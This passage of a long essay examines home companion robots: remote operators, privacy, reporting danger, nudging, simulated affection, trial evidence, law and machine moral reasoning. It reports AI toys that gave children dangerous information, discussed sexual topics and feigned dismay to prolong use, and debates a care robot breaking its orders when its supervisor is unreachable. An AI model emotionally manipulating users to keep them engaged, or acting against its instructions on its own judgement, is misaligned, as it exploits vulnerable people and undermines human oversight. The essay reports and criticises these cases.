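| The robot alerts her doctor | Whoever set up the alerts | Emma's, or her daughter's if no alert goes out |
| The police ask for the recording | The law, and the maker if it chooses to resist | That of everyone in the recording |

### Remote workers in the home

According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, the first buyers of 1X's humanoid NEO must agree, before the robot arrives, that company employees wearing virtual-reality headsets can see into the home through its cameras and control it. The employees can also hear through the robot, according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. Fortune (2025) noted that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it in 2025. A year later, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры,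 но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described a robot that was on sale but still controlled by an operator in a headset.

1X wants the recordings because it uses them to train the robot to work alone. "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product," its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told reporters. Besides closing off rooms and blurring people, owners can use an app to choose when an operator may take over and for which tasks, and they can block any session, according to The Jerusalem Post. Børnich acknowledged that a security breach is always possible.

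These controls are useful, but they belong to the owner. If Emma's daughter has the app on her phone, she could approve a session while Emma is in her nightdress. Blurring a person doesn't disguise her voice or hide the pill bottles and bank letters on the table. Visitors who don't want to appear have to know that somebody may be watching. As long as the operators do most of the work, an owner who blocks them has a $20,000 robot that does very little, which would be hardest on someone as dependent as Emma. Before signing, Emma would also want to know whether 1X blurs the recordings it stores, how long it keeps them and who else receives copies.

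Worries about privacy do not necessarily put people off home robots. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* reports a poll of 870 of the site's WhatsApp followers about a robot that learns from data collected in their homes. Some 47% were unsure about the data but still thought a housekeeping robot would be "awesome", while 39% called the idea a total breach of privacy. The respondents chose to take part, and liking a robot in a poll did not commit them to having one at home.

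For *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 Americans who owned smart-home devices and had used AI chatbots. Many were interested in having a social robot, but they found it hard to work out what risks such an unfamiliar machine might pose. Their interest is therefore weak evidence that they would accept those risks if they understood them.

### How older people behave when watched

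In a 2012 experiment described in *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors in a Home*, Caine, Šabanović and Carter asked 18 people aged 69 to 88 to keep a secret. Each participant named someone who might one day care for them and imagined that this person was watching through a device. The device was a camera on the wall for six people, a robot that stayed in one place for another six, and a robot that followed them around for the rest. The participants then had to prepare a surprise party for the person they had named, which included phoning a guest, hanging a banner and putting on a "happy birthday" T-shirt.

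Four of the six people under the wall camera tried to hide what they were doing, compared with one of six for each robot. Participants covered the lens, hid behind furniture, walked backwards and spoke vaguely on the phone. The researchers had predicted more hiding from the robots, because a machine that follows people around constantly reminds them that they are being watched. They call the difference significant at p = 0.057, but that figure comes from a one-sided test in the direction opposite to their prediction. A two-sided test on the same counts gives about 0.11, so the difference could well be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that some older people will change what they do at home to avoid being seen.

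Participants also rated how comfortable they would feel doing various things at home, before and after they met the device. Afterwards they were less comfortable with sex and showering but slightly more comfortable with exercising or dancing. Those who met the mobile robot became more comfortable with drinking alcohol, by 1.67 points, while the camera group did not change. Caine and colleagues suggest that people may have expected the mobile robot to find them if they drank too much. Emma might feel the same way, but could change her mind if she learned that the robot had told her daughter about her drinking.

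Being watched can bother someone even if the robot shares nothing it records. *Rethinking privacy in the age of social robots*, a thesis on household companions, argues that robot ethics has defined privacy too narrowly, as the proper distribution of information. A person may also want to be alone while washing, and a robot in the bathroom prevents that even if it deletes every image.

### What a family may ask the robot

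A robot that serves several people learns things about each of them that the others might like to know. For *Our business, not the robot's*, Levinson, McKinney and colleagues (2024) held workshops on this with eight families at a science museum. They analysed the conversations of six families, each a parent with a child aged 7 to 11. Parent and child separately answered 36 questions about Haru, Honda's prototype tabletop robot, and then had to agree on joint answers. The questions included whether Haru may remember a girl's favourite cookie, tell someone else about it, or tell her parents that she ate an extra one.

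Parents and children initially agreed on about half the questions. The children were more willing to let the robot, Haru, do things, and the answers the families gave jointly were closer to the parents' views. Explaining which sensors the robot would use did not significantly change the answers. No family would let Haru tell a toy company what a child wanted.

However, the parents did not want the robot to inform on their families. When her daughter said that the robot could report the extra cookie, one mother replied that a robot "doesn't need to tattle on you" and that she wanted to hear the truth from the girl. Another mother wanted to be able to sneak food, or walk into the kitchen naked, without the robot seeing her, but her seven-year-old son thought it should watch for burglars. An 11-year-old changed her mind about letting the robot reveal a girl's favourite cookie, reasoning that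 a girl who wanted somebody to know "would tell someone herself".

The six families chose to attend a robot workshop, so their answers cannot show how common these views are, and none of them had lived with Haru. But the 11-year-old's answer would make a good rule for Emma's flat. If Emma's daughter asks how much her mother drank last night, the robot could tell her to ask Emma. It would have to give the same reply when Emma drank nothing, because refusing to answer only after she drank would reveal that she had. A written rule like this may still fail in practice, since many of the planners that Han and colleagues tested gave privacy little weight.

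People expect more protection when the information is medical. According to *User expectations of privacy in robot assisted therapy*, users are likely to regard what a therapy robot learns about them as private. The Americans interviewed by Bell and colleagues expected HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health records, to cover a home robot used for medical purposes, but it currently does not. Emma's doctor has a legal duty to keep what she says about her drinking confidential, but if she tells a robot bought from a shop, she may have only the maker's privacy policy to rely on.

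### Whether a robot should have to report danger

Some dangers may justify breaking a confidence. In *If You See Something, Say Something* (Denver Law Review, 2021), Zenor asks what an AI system in the home should do when it detects signs of alcoholism, depression or violence.

American law generally imposes a duty to report crimes or rescue others only on people with a particular responsibility for someone else. Teachers, doctors and social workers, for example, must report child abuse in most states. Similar rules protect elderly and disabled people. About a third of states require everyone to report child abuse, and about a dozen specifically require it of people who process photographs. Photo laboratories are probably the closest precedent for robot companies, because they also see their customers' private lives while providing an ordinary service.

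Zenor reasons that an AI counsellor supplied by a health-care facility would have to report serious danger, as a human counsellor must. A therapist's duty to report usually depends on some combination of an explicit threat, an imminent risk of serious physical harm and an identifiable victim. An ordinary commercial robot would have no duty to report unless it operated in a state that punishes anyone who fails to report abuse.

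A home robot can see much more than a professional does, which the comparison between them leaves out. A doctor sees Emma for fifteen minutes, hears only what she chooses to mention, and has years of training in interpreting it, while a robot may be there when she cries at two in the morning. Zenor recognizes that a robot could listen around the clock and remember everything. That is a reason to set a higher threshold for the robot than for the doctor.

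#### False alarms and lost trust

Facebook tried something similar with a system that looked for signs of suicide risk in what its users wrote. In 2018 the company contacted the police for 3,500 "wellness checks". After the first year, it acknowledged that the system had produced too many false alarms.

Even an accurate robot could raise more false alarms about violence than correct ones, because most homes are peaceful. Suppose that 10,000 homes have robots and that serious violence occurs in 100 of them in a given month. If the robots detect 90% of the violent homes and wrongly flag 5% of the others, they will raise 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Loud arguments, films and grief could all cause false alarms.

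A false alarm can do serious damage. Police may enter a home without a warrant if they reasonably believe that someone inside is hurt or in danger, and once there they may use any drugs in plain view as evidence. A report meant to get help for a depressed man could therefore end in a criminal charge. Zenor adds that officers often lack the training to calm someone in a mental-health crisis, and their attempts can lead to more violence.

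People who know that the robot reports may also stop speaking openly in front of it. Some retired people will walk backwards to protect a surprise party, so someone hiding depression could learn to cry in the bathroom, and the robot would then have the least information about the people it was supposed to protect.

#### Who would be liable

If a robot failed to report, the company that made it would be more likely to face a claim than the robot. The company might have broken a state law that applies to everyone, or a promise in its terms of service. A court might also find the company negligent if it owed the victim a duty of care and could have foreseen the injury. Zenor expects some companies to program their robots to report early to avoid such claims and bad publicity.

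Zenor also considers laws that would protect companies from being sued over reports their machines make. If companies could be sued for failing to report but not for false alarms, they would have an incentive to report too much. Zenor's suggestion that users should opt in to reporting is better, as long as the user personally makes the choice.

Zenor argues that reporting private violence need not be an invasion of privacy. People who invite guests into their homes risk having the guests repeat what they see, and people who bring in an AI system take a similar risk if they know it can report. This argument works for someone who bought the robot and read the terms, but it works poorly for Emma if her daughter had the robot installed. It doesn't work for a visitor who thought the robot was only there to vacuum.

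### Reporting on the user or on someone who harms her

When the danger comes from Emma's own drinking, a robot that reports it reveals her secret for her own good. The objections to paternalism that apply when a robot refuses to bring the whisky also apply here, and a call to her doctor may be harder for her to undo than a refusal. She could decide in advance whom the robot should tell and about what. For instance, she might allow it to ring her daughter if Emma isn't up by noon, but not to count her drinks. If she is unconscious on the floor, the robot should call an ambulance, since few people would want that kept secret.

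If somebody is hurting Emma, that person has a much weaker claim to keep their conduct secret. But Emma still has a say, because she has to live with what happens next. In Albuquerque in 2017, a man threatened his girlfriend with a gun, and investigators believed that an Amazon Echo speaker called 911. On police recordings, she tells it to make the call, although Amazon disputed that the device could do so. Emergency dispatchers then rang the house, and when the man saw the number, he assaulted her and later held her hostage. She survived.

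Zenor proposes that a machine could warn the possible victim before it reports anything, and do so discreetly, because abusers often control what their victims do. A home robot could wait until Emma was alone and ask whether she wanted help. If she were in immediate danger and could not answer, it would have to call for help without asking her.

The person hurting a user may also control the robot. Abusers already use phones, security cameras and smart-home devices to watch their partners. If Emma's daughter were hitting her and held the administrator's account, a robot that sent its alerts to the administrator would warn the attacker. Makers therefore need to give the robot a way to report abuse that the administrator cannot see or switch off. This is one of the few settings the owner should not control.

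In a third kind of case, the user harms someone else. If Emma hit her young grandson, she could not reasonably expect the robot to keep it secret, and the boy is too young to decide whether to ask for help. The duty to report child abuse is meant for cases like this. This does not mean the robot should report every offence it sees, such as the teenager's marijuana in the smart home that Liao and colleagues described. Under a blanket rule to report safety hazards, like the one in the planner with 63 rules, the robot would not distinguish hitting the grandson from the teenager's marijuana or Emma's third whisky.

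### The robot's record as evidence

Even a robot that reports nothing leaves a record that others may want. In one murder case, the police requested data from the suspect's Amazon Echo. Amazon opposed the request in 2017, citing the constitutional protection of free speech, until the suspect agreed to release the recordings. Police access therefore depended first on the company and then on the device's owner, and nobody else whose voice was recorded had the same power.

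Salvini, Pattinson, Winfield and colleagues, in *On Robots with Reasoning Capabilities and Human-like Appearance and Behaviour*, examine the value of such records as evidence in court. In one scenario, an older woman who lives alone is found unconscious while her care robot behaves erratically. The robot cannot testify because it is not a legal person, but a court might admit its account of the evening.

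Suppose the robot's account is that a woman named Emma refused its help at ten past eleven. There are several reasons to be cautious about this account. The software may have produced it afterwards, and it need not match what determined the robot's behaviour. A judge who knows little about AI may trust it more than a neighbour's memory. Courts in the United Kingdom also presume that a computer was working properly unless someone shows otherwise. Doing so usually takes an expert, whom many families could not afford. The expert may also need help from the manufacturer, which may be the company the family is suing.

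The record may also be used for a purpose nobody designed it for, a problem known as function creep. Salvini and colleagues give the example of a car maker that sets its drowsiness alarm to go off at the first possible sign, to reduce its liability. A robot maker could have the same reason to label Emma intoxicated after one glass. The label would do little harm if the robot used it only to keep her away from the stairs. But if her daughter later went to court to take over her finances, a log of 40 "intoxicated" evenings would look like a measurement of her drinking.

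A robot may be the only witness to an accident, including one it caused, which is a good argument for keeping some record. In a survey about self-driving cars, 73% of respondents wanted to ban driving software that could not recall a collision. A home robot would not have to store everything to meet this need. It could continually overwrite its recordings and save the last few minutes only after a fall, a collision or an emergency call. Salvini and colleagues want investigators always to be able to extract the raw data, not just the robot's explanation of it. Emma and her lawyer would need the same access, without having to ask the maker for permission.

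## How a robot influences its user

A robot could get Emma to drink less even if it fetched every whisky she asked for and told nobody. It might bring a jug of water with the glass, let its head droop when she takes the first sip, or suggest ringing her daughter at six o'clock, when she usually asks for a drink. Someone at the company would have chosen these behaviours. Emma may never notice that a suggestion was timed to influence her, so she may not object to it as she could to a refusal.

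### Nudges and displays of emotion

A nudge steers people's behaviour while leaving all their options open. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularized the term, give the example of a cash machine that returns the card before it pays out, so that people seldom forget it. A home robot has more ways to nudge, and Borenstein and Arkin list speech, posture, distance and touch in *Robotic Nudges*. They suspect that a small gesture may change behaviour more than a lecture would.

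Researchers have tried many of these methods to improve people's health. Among the studies reviewed in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change* (2026), nine used robots that adapted their message to the individual, five used robots that held the user's gaze, and four used robots that moved closer while persuading. One robot called a caregiver over Skype when the user missed a dose of medicine. The review classifies this as social support, though a user might feel that the robot was informing on her.

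These counts show what researchers tried, not whether it worked. A 2008 weight-loss study by Cory Kidd and Cynthia Breazeal provides better evidence that a physical robot makes a difference. People recorded their eating and exercise for nearly twice as long with a small robot as with a computer or a paper log, though keeping records longer doesn't necessarily mean losing more weight.

A robot's displays of emotion influence users by making them feel responsible for it. Borenstein and Arkin cite some evidence that people are more likely to do what a robot asks if it shows emotion while asking. They also describe how people are visibly affected when they watch Pleo, a robot dinosaur, cry out after someone pushes it over. The robot that protested about its soda-can tower may have influenced people in the same way.

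A robot that reacts to its user's feelings has to recognize them first. The Chinese company UBTech launched a series of lifelike humanoids in June 2026, and China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026) reports that their software recognizes more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. But according to Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), a review of systems that detect emotion from faces found that they did worst on older faces, and that anger and neutral expressions were among the hardest to identify. A robot might therefore mistake Emma's neutral expression for sadness while she is reading and try to cheer her up.

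### Attachment and design for longer use

People are more likely to take suggestions from someone they like. ElliQ, a tabletop companion robot, starts conversations several times a day and learns which suggestions its user accepts. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) reports that many early users who had kept one for at least six months considered it a friend. Intuition Robotics, which makes ElliQ, assesses users' "trust" by how often, how consistently, in how many ways and how deeply they interact with it. These are mostly measures of use, and a lonely person might use a robot a lot without trusting it.

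A company gains from longer use, because a robot that people talk to all day is easier to sell and produces more data. Intuition Robotics has adopted a code of ethics that addresses this incentive. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the code in full. It requires the robot to limit how often it approaches the user each day, encourage contact with other people, and never use the relationship to sell extra products. The company's chief executive and product lead co-wrote the paper, so it is better evidence of what the company has promised than of how the robot behaves.

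In *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program* (2024), Intuition Robotics advertises more than 30 interactions a day as a sign of success. The company classes three quarters of these as improving the user's wellbeing, and many may be brief reminders. Even so, Berlinger and colleagues interpret the code as rejecting measures that prioritize time with the robot over time with people. The number of interactions with the robot does not show whether the user has spoken to anyone else.

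The code also requires the robot to act in the user's best interest and, "when possible", to follow her wishes in what it suggests. Emma's interests and wishes could conflict, and the code does not define "possible". The company's practice is clearer. If a caregiver proposes a goal, ElliQ presents it to the user and promotes it only if she agrees, so Emma could say no if her daughter proposed two dry days a week. However, health professionals connected to the robot can set some goals themselves, such as medication instructions.

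Frequent prompting may also put people off. Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that ElliQ's approaches surprised or annoyed some users. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* cites other studies in which people felt that robots that started conversations were intrusive, patronizing or a threat to their independence.

### Nudging an owner to treat other people better

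Borenstein and Arkin ask whether a companion robot may nudge its owner for somebody else's benefit. In their example, the robot taps a working parent to draw attention to a child who has been watching television alone for a long time. A robot could also look disappointed when a child refuses to share a toy, or suggest volunteering for a literacy campaign when its owner has a free evening.

The main objection is that deliberately manipulating a rational adult fails to respect her, even for a good purpose. Paternalism doesn't excuse these nudges either, since they are meant to benefit someone other than the user. Borenstein and Arkin add that some people would see them as tampering with a person's character, and that other people could use the same techniques to win votes or sell things. The robot's maker also has to decide what counts as better behaviour. Borenstein and Arkin use John Rawls's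 theory of justice as an illustration and accept that other theories would lead to different instructions for a robot.

In one respect, though, a nudge for another person's sake is easier to defend than a paternalistic one. Mill thought that preventing harm to others was the proper reason for interfering with someone's liberty. The objection from autonomy is therefore strong against reminding Emma to volunteer, since she does not owe her evenings to a literacy campaign. It is much weaker against tapping a parent on the shoulder, since a neglected child has a claim on the parent's attention.

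Thaler and Sunstein's general reply to such objections is that no design is neutral, so the maker might as well choose one that pushes people in a good direction. Even a robot that says nothing about the child affects what the parent does. Their premise is largely true, but it doesn't justify every nudge. A staircase affects how much people walk, but a robot can also observe a particular user and pick the moment when she is most likely to give in. If some influence is unavoidable, the maker has good reason to tell users which influence it chose and let them change it.

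Borenstein and Arkin describe three levels of control without choosing between them. Under "opt in", the robot nudges the user only after she has switched nudging on. Under "opt out", it nudges her until she switches nudging off. People tend to keep default settings, so the maker's choice will stand in most homes. Under "no way out", she cannot switch nudging off, as with the speed limiters in some cars.

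An opt-in setting suits reminders about charity, and Emma should be the one who turns it on. If her daughter could add a reminder for Emma to phone her, Emma would hear her daughter's wishes from a robot she trusts and might mistake them for the robot's own advice. A setting that the user can't turn off is hard to justify unless it is meant to prevent serious harm to another person.

### Whether simulated affection deceives

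A robot's suggestions influence its user more if she feels that it cares about her. Philosophers disagree about whether giving her that feeling wrongs her.

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow argued against robot companions for older people in 2006. Nyholm (2023) explains in *Social Robots and Society* that they think a relationship can be meaningful only between beings capable of affection and concern for each other. A robot has no such feelings, so if a person takes comfort in thinking it cares, her comfort depends on a mistake. The Sparrows think deliberately encouraging this mistake does her no real good.

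The weakest step in their argument is from taking comfort in a robot to being deluded about it. People cry over characters in novels without believing that they exist, and someone may call ElliQ a friend while knowing that it is a machine. The argument is stronger for a person with dementia, who may not be able to keep in mind that the robot is a machine.

Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey argue that a robot can deceive people, even if its designer did not intend it to, when its appearance or behaviour leads them to credit it with feelings or understanding that it lacks. They worry that relatives and care homes will then leave dependent people with robots, and that these people will get fewer visits. They also worry that encouraging an old woman to fuss over a robot treats her like a child.

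The first worry is a prediction about what families and care homes will do, so it needs evidence from homes that use robots. The second worry is weakest when the woman understands what the robot is and enjoys it. Taking the robot away to protect her dignity would override her own judgement about what is dignified.

John Danaher argues that we judge other people's feelings by their consistent behaviour, because we cannot observe those feelings directly. If a robot consistently behaved as a caring companion does, we would have the same grounds for treating it as one, and its affection would not be deceptive just because different machinery produced it. Danaher applies the charge of betrayal only to robots that conceal what they can do, such as one that turns its head away while a hidden camera keeps recording.

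This argument has two weak points. We infer feelings from people's behaviour partly because they are built like us and were not programmed by a company, and we know that neither is true of a robot. Today's robots also cannot sustain the behaviour that the argument relies on. Nyholm describes an imagined care robot that gives an older person bad advice about what to wear. The person falls ill, and the company cites small print to deny all blame. A friend who had made the same mistake could at least take responsibility for it. Danaher also worries that people who form relationships with robots may go out less and passively accept whatever the machines give them.

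ElliQ's code requires the robot to remind users that it is not human. This addresses one false belief but not the one that troubles the Sparrows, since a robot could say that it is a machine and then say that it had missed Emma all morning.

How much this matters depends on what the robot is for. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015), in *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, distinguish activities done for an external goal from those done mainly for their own sake. Many activities are both. Lifting a patient out of bed gets her into a wheelchair, but it also gives her and the carer a chance to build trust. The purpose of a reminder to take a tablet is to get Emma to take it, so a friendly tone makes little moral difference. If she wants company on the anniversary of her husband's death, the company is itself the goal, and a robot that seems to share her grief is offering a feeling it does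 not have.

### What controlled trials have found

Randomized trials are the best way to find out whether companion robots help people, which is a separate question from whether the robots deceive them. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, Murayama and Takase (2025) randomly assigned 73 lonely people living alone in and around Tokyo to have a small talking robot for four weeks or to go without one. The 68 who finished had an average age of 82, and 94% were women. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.1 points more in the robot group (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9). The researchers had designed the trial around a difference of 7 points, which they considered meaningful.

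Human operators, working in shifts, wrote the robot's replies. The trial therefore shows that lonely people benefit a little when somebody answers them kindly through a robot, but it is weaker evidence about a robot that runs on AI. Participants filled in the last questionnaire when staff collected the robot, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted or whether they missed the robot.

The trial also bears on the Sharkeys' prediction. Contact with friends and family differed between the groups by only 0.1 contacts a month. But the confidence interval ran from 7.6 fewer to 7.8 more, so the trial was too small to rule out a considerable loss of human contact.

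The largest well-known trial of a robot pet tested PARO, a furry robotic seal. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) studied 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. One group had 15 minutes with PARO three times a week for ten weeks. Another had the same sessions with a PARO with its robotic features switched off, and a third received only usual care.

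On video, people with the working seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those receiving usual care, though the effects were small. They also looked at and talked to the seal more than people with the switched-off one did. After ten weeks, mood and agitation were no better with the working seal than with the switched-off one, and staff ratings of agitation did not differ between any of the groups. In weeks 1 and 5, people with the working seal showed slightly more anger than those receiving usual care. The researchers filmed everyone again in week 15, five weeks after the sessions ended, and found no differences in anger or anxiety.

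This result matters for the dispute over deception because a care home has less reason to simulate a living animal if a soft toy that doesn't respond lifts people's mood about as well as a robot that does. But the switched-off seal still looked like an animal, so some residents may have taken it for one.

In *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, Kim and Jeon (2026) reviewed 34 randomized trials with 2,476 participants, including children and older people. They could combine the results of 20 trials. In the table, 0.2 counts as a small benefit, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large.

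| Outcome | Trials | Average benefit | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 | 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.84 |
| Stress and pain | 6 | 0.53 | −0.48 to 1.53 |
| Social and communication skills | 5 | 0.45 | −0.52 to 1.42 |
| Agitation | 4 | 0.32 | −0.07 to 0.71 |
| Depression | 7 | 0.20 | −0.08 to 0.49 |
| Cognitive function | 4 | 0.18 | −0.62 to 0.98 |
| Quality of life | 5 | 0.15 | −0.41 to 0.71 |

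Only the first result is statistically significant, and removing almost any one of its six trials makes it non-significant. Kim and Jeon rate the certainty of that result as low and the certainty of the others as very low, and conclude that the evidence does not yet support routine use. They did not combine results on loneliness.

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) did combine results from different studies, for older people without dementia. Across ten studies of robots, voice assistants and chatbots, loneliness fell by 0.35 on the same kind of scale. The average fall in the four robot studies was 0.48, but with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.94. These figures compare people before and after they used the device, with no control group, so they include any improvement that would have happened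 anyway. None of the studies had assessors who were unaware of who had received the device.

Few studies last long enough to show what happens after the novelty wears off. Jin, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Effects of Social Care Robots on Depression and Psychosocial Well-being*, found that benefits faded over time in several of the studies they reviewed. *A five-case series of 18-month home use of a conversational companion robot* followed five women aged 85 to 90 with mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. Their scores on psychological scales did not consistently improve, yet four of the five wanted to keep using the robot. Emma might likewise enjoy a robot that brought her no measurable benefit, and her enjoyment would be a good reason to have one, as long as nobody had sold it to her as a treatment.

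The benefit may also go to someone other than the user. In *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, 85 people with dementia had sessions with the robot seal once or three times a week for a month. Three sessions a week reduced the burden on carers, but the improvement in the participants' own symptoms was not statistically significant.

### What ElliQ's users report

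ElliQ has no comparable trial to support it, but its maker, Intuition Robotics, advertised a "95% reduction in loneliness" among older New Yorkers who received one from the state's Office for the Aging. The office's director told Fortune (2023) that 95% of users reported a reduction, which is a different claim. It could be true even if each user's loneliness fell by only a tenth, in which case the company's figure would be badly wrong.

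ICAA's *ROBOPAL ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95 among NYC older adults* (2023) describes a joint state and company pilot with more than 800 people. But Broadbent and colleagues, who include company staff, explain that the 95% figure came from 107 people who had kept the robot for at least 30 days, so it leaves out people who gave up in the first month.

The same paper reports a larger survey across 15 programmes in the United States and Canada. Of 278 users approached, 173 answered, after having the robot for more than nine months on average. About 80% agreed that they felt less lonely with it, 74% said their quality of life was better or very much better, and 56% said it helped them connect with other people. Those who answered had used the robot on more days than those who didn't answer.

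ElliQ itself asked its users these questions. Someone who thinks of the robot as a friend may be reluctant to tell it that it hasn't helped, so the attachment the company hopes to create could inflate the results. Broadbent and colleagues call for randomized trials. These matter more now that public money is involved. According to Berlinger and colleagues, Washington State's Medicaid programme began paying for ElliQ in 2026.

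### Talking toys for children

The evidence on AI toys comes mainly from consumer tests. In November 2025 the American consumer group PIRG published *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report on its tests of toys that run on AI chatbots. Some of the toys told PIRG's staff where to find matches or knives, and Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy, discussed sexual topics in detail. FoloToy then temporarily stopped selling the bear.

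Some of the toys also acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to leave. This display of emotion is designed to prolong use, and it is aimed at children too young to recognize that the emotion is simulated or why the toy displays it. The testers were adults who pressed the toys to find out what they would say. The results show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often a child would encounter such a failure or whether a toy that begs a child to stay does lasting harm.

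### What the law requires

Lawmakers have mostly written rules for chatbots and AI systems in general, and these can also cover robots.

| Rule | Status | Does it cover physical robots? |
|---|---|---|
| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes, if the robot can sustain a relationship and meet social needs; it exempts simple voice-assistant speakers |
| Manipulation ban in the EU AI Act | Has applied since 2 February 2025 | Yes, because it covers AI systems whatever their form |
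| China's measures on human-like AI services | Draft published in December 2025 | The draft's wording is broad enough to include a talking robot |
| EU Toy Safety Regulation | In force since January 2026, applies from August 2030 | Yes, if the robot is a toy |

California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, and to disclose that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. They must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. Emma is an adult and nobody would mistake ElliQ for a person, so the law would change little for her beyond the suicide procedure. The Sparrows and the Sharkeys worry about people who believe that a machine cares, while the disclosure rule addresses only the belief that the chatbot is human.

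The EU ban is closer to their concern. It prohibits purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and, separately, the exploitation of vulnerability due to age or disability. Both prohibitions apply only if the practice distorts a person's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. They would probably cover a robot that pressed a confused man to hand over his savings, but almost certainly not one that sighed over Emma's whisky or kept her chatting when she had meant to phone a friend.

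The Chinese draft went further on attachment. Under it, providers could not make replacing social contact or creating dependence a design goal, and they had to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also barred services that imitate an older user's relatives. That could affect products like Hyodol, the South Korean doll that talks like a grandchild, if "relatives" includes invented ones. A final version could differ on any of these points.

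China's debate turned to robots after UBTech launched its humanoids, which start at 119,800 yuan (about $17,600) and drew more than 13,000 advance orders. China Daily reports that on 4 July 2026 two industry bodies issued an initiative on humanoids for emotional companionship, while experts and regulators called for clear ethical boundaries. UBTech says its robots are "not boyfriends, girlfriends or partners". The initiative is not legally binding, and lonely buyers can still become attached to the robots however the company labels them.

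The new EU toy rules will require makers to consider the risks that digital toys pose to children's mental health, but the rules will not apply until August 2030. A child who gets a talking bear at five this Christmas will be almost nine by then.

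## Should robots reason about their own conduct?

Neither the law nor a company's code of ethics can cover every decision a home robot will have to make. When no rule quite fits, the robot can follow the closest one, ask a person, or work out for itself what it ought to do. Researchers call a machine that works this out for itself an artificial moral agent, and they disagree about whether anyone should build one.

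Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an artificial moral agent. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, use the term only for robots that reason about morality, beyond questions of safety, without human input at the time. Anderson, Neely and colleagues (2019), in their reply, also include Moor's implicit ethical agents, such as a robot with a soft, pinch-free body. Nobody objects to those, so the serious dispute is about robots that do the moral reasoning themselves.

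### Situations nobody planned for

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz imagines a robot that looks after a largely immobile person at home. It has orders to consult a remote supervisor before giving any medicine. One morning the person is in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows the drug would do no harm, but it can't reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down. It must either break its orders or leave the person in pain.

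An engineer might try to patch the robot's rules, and Scheutz follows such patches to see where they lead:

1. The engineer lists forbidden actions. The robot may then stand still while someone suffers.
2. The engineer forbids standing still as well. In some situations every option is now forbidden, and the robot has no instruction left.
3. The engineer lets it pick the most useful of the forbidden options. But its measure of usefulness may take no account of how badly each option would hurt someone.
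4. The engineer adds moral costs to that measure. The robot might still call for help and wait, when it could have carried a badly wounded person to hospital, because carrying uses too much energy.

Scheutz concludes that the robot needs explicit ideas of obligation, norm and value, and a way to reason with them when they conflict.

The painkiller case by itself doesn't prove this. Once somebody has described it, a designer can deal with it, for instance by having the supervisor approve one emergency dose in advance. Scheutz argues that cases nobody has described will always turn up. That is surely true of homes, though some of the examples call for better sensing rather than better ethics. In one, a robot vacuum that can't detect the cat sitting on it starts up, and the cat sprains its ankle jumping off.

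Another reason to have robots represent norms is so that they can explain their conduct. A robot could justify a block on alcohol by repeating an explanation its maker wrote, but it would have to reason at least a little to respond sensibly when Emma answers that the whisky is for a fruit cake.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan describe three kinds of situation in which making a robot safe may not be enough: doing nothing may let someone come to harm, one person's safety may conflict with another's, or safety may conflict with something else that matters, such as autonomy. They think the robot should make the judgement itself only when handing it to a person is impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

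That condition rules out much more at home than on the road. Formosa and Ryan's main example is a self-driving car about to crash, which has no time to consult anyone. Emma's robot usually has time to ask her what she wants or ring her daughter, so the case for letting it decide alone applies only in emergencies, when the connection is lost, or when people can't answer.

### Seven reasons and the objections to them

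Colin Allen and Wendell Wallach, two of the field's founders, called artificial moral agents "necessary and, in a weak sense, inevitable". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject that claim and six other reasons for building such agents. The table lists their objections alongside Formosa and Ryan's replies.

| Reason to build them | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Robots will inevitably work where lives are at stake | Machines already do so without a moral role. Corti, an AI system, listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but a human operator decides | Some robots must act before a person can |
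| They would prevent harm | Guards, sensors and limits on use do that already | Safety can't settle whose safety comes first |
| Robots are too complex to predict | Restrict where people use them. Nobody can predict the program AlphaGo's next move, but it only plays the board game Go | Care robots can't stay inside a board game |
| The public would trust them more | People rely on machines and don't trust them as they trust people, and unpredictability gives them little reason to start | Trust may rise or fall, depending on the robot and its use |
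| They would refuse immoral requests | It is often unclear which requests are immoral | Such cases call for judgement, which a fixed rule can't supply |
| They would reason better than people | This assumes that we know the moral truth, and people would lose practice | A machine can weigh reasons in a split second, when a person can only react |
| Building them would teach us about morality | Human judgement depends on emotion, evolution and circumstance more than on ethical theory | The Andersons' program found a principle that they say nobody had stated before |

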